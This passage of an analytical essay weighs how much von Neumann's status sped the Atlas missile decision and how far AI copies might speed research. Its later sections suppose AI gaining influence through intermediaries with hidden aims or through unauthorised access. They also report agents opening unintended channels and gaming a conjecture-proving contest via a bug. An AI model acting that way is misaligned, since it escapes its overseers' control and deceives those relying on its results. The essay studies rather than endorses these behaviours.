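Bruno Augenstein, a 30-year-old physicist at RAND, had finished a similar analysis in November 1953. He briefed senior Air Force officers and the Teapot Committee in December, and RAND published his report on 8 February 1954, two days before the committee submitted its own. The table uses Gainor's figures, with the dates converted from years.

| | Existing Atlas plan | Augenstein, RAND | Teapot Committee |
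|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead weight | 3,000 pounds | 1,500 pounds | 1,500 pounds |
| Permitted miss | 1,500 feet | 3,000 feet | At least two, probably three, nautical miles |
| Missile ready for use | About 1965 | Before 1960 | 1960 to 1962 |

Augenstein and the committee agreed that lighter hydrogen bombs made the missile practical and that the Air Force should hurry. But the committee would accept a miss of two to three nautical miles (roughly 12,000 to 18,000 feet), four to six times what Augenstein would have allowed. If his figure had become the requirement, the guidance system might have taken longer to develop. The committee also told the Air Force to reorganise the project, advice that von Neumann and his colleagues were well placed to give.

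The two analyses were not independent, because the committee heard Augenstein's results two months before it reported and both relied on forecasts by the small group of scientists who understood the new bombs. But Augenstein finished his work in the month the committee first met, so he can't have copied its conclusions. For the central finding, Augenstein was therefore a substitute for von Neumann, ready at about the same time.

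Augenstein also has a claim to credit, but his obituary in the Palisadian-Post, his local newspaper, overstated it by saying that his memorandum had made the missile "a top national priority". The priority the missile received in May 1954, after both reports, applied only within the Air Force. The Air Force Historical Foundation records that it became a national priority in 1955, after another panel, under James Killian, had recommended this.

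### What von Neumann's name added

If Augenstein could supply the analysis, von Neumann mostly added the ability to get people to act on it. We don't know how the Air Force would have responded to RAND's report alone, because Gardner used both reports to support his case. RAND's experience in 1950 suggests that officers might have been sceptical again. But in 1950 RAND had both a weaker reputation and a weaker argument, because it couldn't yet point to a lightweight hydrogen bomb.

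Eminent advisers had not been enough to speed up Atlas before. In December 1952, weeks after the first hydrogen bomb test, a committee under Clark Millikan, a leading aeronautical scientist, advised the Air Force not to accelerate the project until engineers had developed adequate components. Millikan then served on the Teapot Committee, which recommended accelerating it. He may have changed his mind because of better forecasts of warhead weight, von Neumann's persuasion or both.

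How much von Neumann's reputation mattered depends on why the Air Force had been slow to pursue long-range missiles. The political scientist Edmund Beard blamed the Air Staff's attachment to bombers and argued that when lighter warheads removed one objection, its officers raised others. If he was right, a less eminent committee might have failed. Gainor replies that early atomic bombs were too weak to make an inaccurate missile worthwhile, and that officers had good technical reasons to wait. In that case, they would probably have soon supported the missile without von Neumann, especially since a test on 1 March 1954 showed that lighter hydrogen bombs worked.

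Gainor's technical argument is stronger, but his own evidence shows that the Air Staff did resist. It also shows that others were already open to persuasion. In January, K. T. Keller, who had directed the Pentagon's missile work until September 1953, read what was probably a draft of the committee's report and wrote that he liked "the whole program". Air Force commanders also feared that the Army would take over long-range missiles if the Air Force refused.

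If von Neumann had been unavailable, Gardner could have asked another member to chair the committee, such as George Kistiakowsky, the Harvard chemist who had worked on the wartime bomb. With the March test and Augenstein's report as support, that committee might have won approval within a few months. At the other extreme, the Air Force might have waited for Killian's panel in February 1955, which would have delayed the decision by eleven months. Killian's panel was endorsing a programme that already existed, so it might have been more cautious without one. Von Neumann probably saved between a few months and a year, or slightly more if officials had kept hesitating.

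This is much less than the five years that Augenstein expected the Air Force to gain by changing its plan. That gain depended on the decision itself, Allen's nose cone, the hydrogen bomb and the work of thousands of engineers. Bair, who studied the missile's development, likewise found that no single breakthrough or leader was responsible for it, and emphasised the roles of Gardner and Schriever.

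The committee was right about the missile. Atlas first flew in June 1957 and entered service in 1959, near the early end of the committee's forecasts. Kistiakowsky later wrote in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* that progress had been faster than people expected in 1953–54. He had helped to start the programme he was judging, but the dates support his claim.

### Status as a stock built from past results

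The objection that this division is unfair to von Neumann is largely correct. Gardner valued his name because of what he had already discovered, and a less able von Neumann would never have been asked. Counting the missile decision as a product of status therefore hides the ability that produced the status.

The division is still useful because status can be built up through one kind of work and used later in another. Von Neumann had built his up over three decades and could use it within a week, for a decision that needed far less thought than the work that had earned it. Air & Space Forces Magazine observed in 1964 that the missile programme needed very little new research and was mostly "a matter of putting knowledge to work". In 1953, an equally intelligent newcomer could have thought just as well but would have lacked von Neumann's status.

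A simple model shows how the stock grows. Let *S* be a scientist's status now, *q* the recognition that this year's work would earn if nobody knew who had done it, *m* the extra recognition that each unit of existing status attracts, and *d* the share of status that fades as people forget. Then

status next year = *S* × (1 + *m* − *d*) + *q*.

If *m* is smaller than *d*, the advantage from early luck fades, and whoever does consistently better work eventually has more status. If *m* is larger, the advantage grows. In an invented example where *m* − *d* is 0.1, two scientists start together, but one begins with a prize worth 20 units of status and then does work worth 10 a year. A rival whose work is worth 20 a year overtakes in the third year, and one whose work is worth 15 overtakes in the sixth. A rival whose work is worth 12 or less never catches up. So status soon reflects a large difference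 in ability, but may never reflect a small one.

In 1968 Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, described the feedback represented by *m*. He called it the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel that says those who already have will be given more. Scientists tend to choose what to read by the author's reputation. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* summarises Merton's argument that, as a result, two publications of equal merit get unequal recognition. The finance reviewers who judged one manuscript under two names behaved this way. Merton also noticed that when several people share a discovery, the most famous tends to get the credit, much as happened with the EDVAC report.

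Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) measured the effect of a single early success on recent PhDs who had applied for grants in the Netherlands. They compared applicants whose review scores were just above the funding threshold with those whose scores were just below it. The two groups had almost the same scores, so they should have differed little in ability. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners obtained more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000.

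Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the first grant helped winners by enabling them to achieve more. Part of the gap arose because discouraged losers applied less often afterwards. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that winners had more resources, including time, to spend on further applications. The rest of the gap came from how reviewers treated previous winners.

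Money accumulated in this way is a poor guide to the quality of somebody's work. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) found that among Canadian university researchers in three disciplines, scientific impact rose only weakly with funding, and each extra dollar generally added less impact. Researchers who also had money from a second federal council were no more productive than those without it.

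### How long ability takes to become status

Status probably reflects ability well when people differ greatly in ability and others can judge their work. Mathematics fits both conditions well, partly because mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. Even there, the Olympiad participants from poor countries had far fewer publications and citations than equally high scorers from rich countries. The Dutch grants suggest that, among people of similar ability, chance can determine who gets ahead for most of a decade.

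Von Neumann went from his first paper to his chair in Princeton in about eleven years, which is extremely quick. Another twenty years passed before Gardner asked him to evaluate a missile. Mathematical fame alone would probably not have made generals listen. His wartime work gave him a record on weapons, and he had roughly ten years to build on it between his arrival at Los Alamos and the Teapot Committee. The war helped him gain influence with the military sooner, because it created urgent problems and officials could see the results of work on them.

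Borrowing status is much faster. Szilard got Einstein's signature within weeks of deciding he needed it, and Gardner assembled his committee in a few months. Although Augenstein had joined RAND only in 1949, he met senior officers through its connection with the Air Force a month after he finished his analysis. But the person whose status is borrowed can refuse or attach conditions. The members of the Teapot Committee let Gardner use their names to support the missile, but would not put them to von Neumann's warning about the Soviet Union.

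## What greater intelligence would speed up and what would still wait

Suppose a company built an AI system as able as John von Neumann and ran a million copies. Some writers think new technology would then arrive very quickly, because the copies would overcome almost any obstacle, including reluctant officials. Others think the copies would spend most of their time waiting for experiments, factories and permission.

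### Whether better thinking leads to more of it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, traced much of the disagreement to what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its intelligence to design better programs or chips, which make it more intelligent, and so on. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* more. In a simplified version, an improvement worth 1 unit makes possible another worth *k*, which makes possible another worth *k*². If *k* is below 1, the total is

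1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

The AI ends up with 2 units of improvement when *k* is 0.5 and 10 units when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, it keeps improving until it runs out of something else, such as chips.

Yudkowsky gives arguments for both a low and a high *k*. One argument for a low *k* is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further gain. Where that holds, a million von Neumanns would achieve only logarithmically more than one, and going from one to ten would add as much as going from 100,000 to a million. For a high *k*, he points out that evolution did not need ever longer periods for each advance in human intelligence, and that people have never been able to spend the profits of their inventions on larger or faster brains, as an AI could.

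In his example of a very high *k*, an AI works out how to predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the results to build molecular factories. To do this, the AI only needs to be able to place orders. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since made great progress on predicting protein structures, but nobody has built the factories, so structure prediction was not the only obstacle. But AlphaFold does only one kind of task, so it doesn't show what a more general AI could do next.

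Bostrom and Yudkowsky also regard social influence as a cognitive skill. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" an AI might have, and Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2008 essay on AI risk that social skills come from the brain. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent AI could obtain a position the same way it solves any other problem.

Persuasion also depends on the listener. Bohr was brilliant and met Churchill in person, but Churchill did not want what he was offering. Experiments with AI persuaders found large effects that mostly faded within months. Someone far more intelligent than Bohr might still have found an approach that worked, but no advocate in history has been far enough ahead of everyone else to test the idea.

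Another objection to high returns is that research gets harder as a field matures. To keep computer chips improving at the usual rate, the industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Tim Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reply that AI could supply them quickly. They estimate that the combined effect of better chips, more spending and more efficient programs is growing about tenfold a year, which would provide 18 times as many AI researchers in a little over a year. Without the extra spending, growth by their figures would be 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase would take nearly two years. This answers the objection for the thinking part of research, but the AI researchers would still have to run experiments.

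### What better thinkers would wait for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), each more able than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the view that they would transform the world in days and the view that they would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he thinks people should ask in the same way how much extra intelligence would add to a task. He lists five things that could hold it back:

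- The speed of the outside world matters because cells, animals and materials take their own time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex or chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
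- Humans impose constraints, including laws, the rules for clinical trials, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set limits on speed, on the density of chips and on the energy that computing needs.

Amodei expects greater intelligence to make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, but not physical laws. For example, a very able mind might invent a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals. In the formula for time saved, such a mind would at first have to wait for *r*, and would later bring *r* forward.

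He is most optimistic about biology. He thinks that major discoveries such as CRISPR gene editing, which come about once a year, account for more than half of the field's progress, and that enough talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people make many of these discoveries, which often start as small projects and often come years later than they could have.

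The first point is weaker than it looks, because a scientist who makes one discovery gets money, staff and status that help with the next. The second is stronger, but his example exaggerates it. He says that biologists knew of CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. For most of that time they did not know what it was for. In 2007 they first showed by experiment that it protects bacteria against viruses, and by 2012 they had turned it into an editing tool. Cleverer biologists might have done the earlier experiments sooner, but thought alone would not have saved the full 25 years.

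Critics disagree about how much would still hold progress back. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argued that human imperfections, institutions and laws would slow progress more than Amodei allows. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks he describes.

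The Manhattan Project supports the second criticism up to a point. When it ran short of copper, it borrowed silver from the Treasury, but that took official backing as well as ingenuity. Greater intelligence could also tighten the human constraints. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks, since accidents or public anger could lead governments to limit AI. They add that competition between countries might override such limits.

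### How near people already are to the limit

François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI, doubts that intelligence can keep growing. In posts from March 2026, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he described intelligence as a ratio, with an upper bound, that measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into general understanding. He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, since there is little to gain once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that machines are faster and remember more, but thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

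Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, replied that a notebook lets people store more but not think about more things at once. Someone can write down 500 variables but consider only about seven together, and may miss a pattern that appears only across all 500. Biologists had worked on protein structures with computers for decades, and he argues that AlphaFold succeeded because it could consider thousands of interactions together. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built, but whether we call it a tool or a mind doesn't change when a discovery is made.

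Towell grants that people learn from very few examples, and notes that they score about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of puzzles designed by Chollet, on which AI did much worse. That comparison is out of date, because OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on the first version of ARC in December 2024, using a great deal of computing. But o3 had trained on far more data than any person sees, so its score doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as people do.

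In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what it can change in the world. They attribute human power to tools, not raw intelligence, so an extremely capable AI would have little power if people gave it little access. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and the economic effects of AI to take decades.

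They also think that in many fields chance causes most of the remaining error, so that trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Suppose chance contributes *c* points to a forecaster's typical error and avoidable mistakes contribute *m*. If the two are independent,

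total error = √(*c*² + *m*²).

When *c* is 4 and *m* is 3, the total error is 5 points. A perfect thinker would still be wrong by 4 points, only a fifth less.

Their claim is much less plausible for mathematics, where chance plays no part in whether a proof is correct and AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve. It fits persuasion better, since AI did no better than coached debaters when researchers limited its arguments to human length and speed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others. If so, a project that needs several abilities may still have to wait for the one the AI lacks.

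The distinction between capability and power is convincing, but it may matter less if people keep handing decisions to capable systems. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI that could eventually replace people in much of what they do, and objects to calling that "normal".

### Copies, memory and data

Noah Smith thinks Chollet may be right, but argues on Noahpinion that AI could transform the economy without thinking much better than people. One reason is that more data centres can run more copies of it, whereas the number of people can't grow quickly.

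AI can also handle enormous amounts of data. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Nobody at Zeiss knows the whole process, because it consists of countless small techniques spread among the staff. Smith suggests that AI could use sensors throughout a factory to learn such techniques and propose improvements. He also thinks AI may find regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, which he calls "cloud laws". If he is right about factories, AI could shorten building and testing, which faster thinking alone can't do.

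A Noahpinion reader objected that engineers already control many machines they can't fully describe by using simple rules to correct deviations quickly. The reader also thought the idea about factory techniques was speculative. A stronger objection to relying on copies is that they share the original's blind spots. Astra failed in 172 attempts at problems beyond its ability, and more copies of it would probably have failed too. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of identical models can gain as much from working together as human specialists do.

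Current AI systems seem better at carrying out a method than at devising one. ASI-Bench, a test described in the newsletter Turing Post, gave AI 60 research projects in 11 sciences with four levels of help. Scores fell sharply without a written procedure, but only a little further without the rest of the help. Genewein and colleagues likewise doubt that a model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton could reach general relativity, though this is a very demanding standard because no person of that period could have done so either.

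### A ten-year project

A hypothetical project takes ten years, in stages that run one after another. The insight takes one year, calculation one, waiting for somebody to commit the money three, and building and testing five. If AI makes the first two stages a hundred times faster, they take about a week in total and the project takes 8.02 years. If a better advocate also cuts the wait to one year, the project takes 6.02 years. The shorter wait saves two years, slightly more than the 1.98 years saved by the faster insight and calculation.

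The result depends on how the ten years are divided, as the serial-share formula implies. The table gives four hypothetical projects, with all figures in years.

| Project | Insight | Calculation | Waiting | Building and testing | Total with thinking 100 times faster | Total with the wait also cut to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8.02 | 6.02 |
| Mostly thinking | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.07 | 2.07 |
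| Mostly waiting | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8.02 | 4.02 |
| Mostly building | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9.01 | 8.01 |

Better insight can also shorten building and testing by removing steps. Suppose the five years in the original example are spent on prototypes that take a year each, and each has a one in five chance of working, so the project needs five on average. A designer who could raise the chance to one in two would need only two on average. That would save three years, which is more than instantaneous thinking would save. Even a perfect designer would have to build one prototype, so with fast thinking and the original three-year wait the project would still take 4.02 years.

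Los Alamos removed steps by using simulations in place of tests it could not carry out. The Teapot Committee made the missile easier to build by asking for less accuracy.

Money can sometimes substitute for insight. If a sponsor pays for five different prototypes at once, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The average time for building and testing falls from five years to about one and a half, but the project builds seven or eight prototypes on average instead of five. The Manhattan Project reduced its risk in a similar way by pursuing uranium and plutonium together. The calculation assumes that the designs fail independently, but copies of one AI model might produce five designs with the same flaw.

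Years spent waiting for commitment are not always wasted. When the Air Force's advisers laughed at the idea of a long-range missile in 1950, lightweight hydrogen bombs did not yet exist, so a more persuasive advocate might have got the Air Force to start building a much larger rocket than it turned out to need.

### Getting a position without a career

Von Neumann became chair of the Teapot Committee about thirty years after his first paper. An AI system can't have a career like his, but it could gain influence in other ways.

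The quickest way for an AI to gain authority is for an official to delegate decisions to it, which may take only a signature. Competition encourages this. Genewein and colleagues cite the argument that states and organisations which adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that resist lose influence. But officials can't delegate more authority than they have, and they can take it back if the AI disappoints them.

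An AI system could also work through intermediaries, as Szilard did when he used Einstein's signature and Sachs's access to Roosevelt. It could ask a respected scientist to present its proposal, but the scientist could refuse or change it. If the listener learned that the AI had a hidden aim, the proposal would probably become much less persuasive, as the chatbot did in the experiment that revealed its instructions.

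Money would let an AI system order materials and tests, but courts treat AI as property, so whatever it earns belongs to a person or company. A few thousand pounds were enough to find out whether Whittle's engine would run, but Groves could not have bought his priority rating, because the War Production Board had to grant it.

An adviser can earn trust through a record of correct results, which is closest to how von Neumann did it. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time or only 70 per cent. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the 90 per cent figure by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each wrong answer divides them by three. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time would need about 26 answers to bring the odds to 20 to 1.

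In mathematics, an AI system could produce 26 checked answers in days. If it advised on projects that take five years to succeed or fail, it would need at least five years to build a similar record, even if it advised on all 26 at once. Its developer would probably have replaced it by then, and officials would have to decide how much of the old model's record to credit to the new one. Unlike von Neumann, who could attend only one committee at a time, copies of a trusted model could advise every committee at once, although a bad mistake by one would damage the reputation of them all.

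An AI system might also gain access without permission. Genewein and colleagues describe recent incidents in which groups of AI agents sometimes opened unintended communication channels when they could not reach a goal by ordinary means. Unauthorized access might provide computing power, but it would not give an AI the authority to commit a government's money, and people would probably trust the AI with less once they found out.

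### Formal titles and actual reliance

Patent law can refuse to recognize an AI as an inventor without preventing people from using its ideas. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries on inventions he attributed to his AI system, DABUS. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), an American appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that an AI could not be an inventor under British patent law. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention qualifies for one.

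The American court left open whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI's help. A company can name as the inventor a person who contributed enough to the invention. If nobody did, the company may not get a valid patent, and investors may be less willing to pay for building and testing. The rulings could therefore delay funding without delaying the idea itself.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it, so legal responsibility stayed with a person. Despite the title, how much Diella decides depends on whether officials follow its recommendations and whether anybody can overrule it.

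People can rely heavily on an AI that has no job title. According to Noahpinion, after an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, the celebrated mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the result. Anthropic says Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision.

Human approval may also give people little control. An official who has to approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so the AI would in practice make most of the decisions. If the official instead checked a random 20, each could get 24 minutes. That might leave people with more control, provided the official could stop the system after finding a problem.

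An AI can also make a sound judgement but lack the authority to act on it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues thought these agents could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheaters or call in the experimenters.

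### The five types compared

The ratings in brackets in the table show how good the evidence is for each effect. "Strong" means experiments or reliable measurements support it directly. "Moderate" means the evidence is good but indirect, or comes from only a few well-documented cases. "Weak" means the judgement rests mainly on inference or on cases remembered because they succeeded.

| Type of contribution | More intelligence per mind | More or faster minds | Position |
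|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual insight | Large if everything else is ready; none if the idea comes long before its materials (moderate) | Helps with problems at the edge of a mind's ability, but little with those beyond it (moderate) | Small for having the idea; large for getting others to use it (moderate) |
| Calculation | Can avoid much of the work by finding a good approximation (moderate) | Very large for the calculation, but only for its share of the schedule (strong) | Small, apart from access to machines and information (weak) |
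| Persistence | Helps in judging which rejected ideas deserve more work (weak) | Large if a computer can test each attempt cheaply; otherwise small (weak) | Large, because it provides a salary, a workshop and permission to continue (moderate) |
| Advocacy | Modest for general ability; specific training adds more (moderate) | Large within a conversation, but mostly gone within months (strong) | Often decisive for reaching those who control the money (moderate) |
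| Project management | Modest but clear improvement in what teams produce (moderate) | Quicker decisions, with little effect on physical work (weak) | Often decisive for supplies, staff and priority (moderate) |
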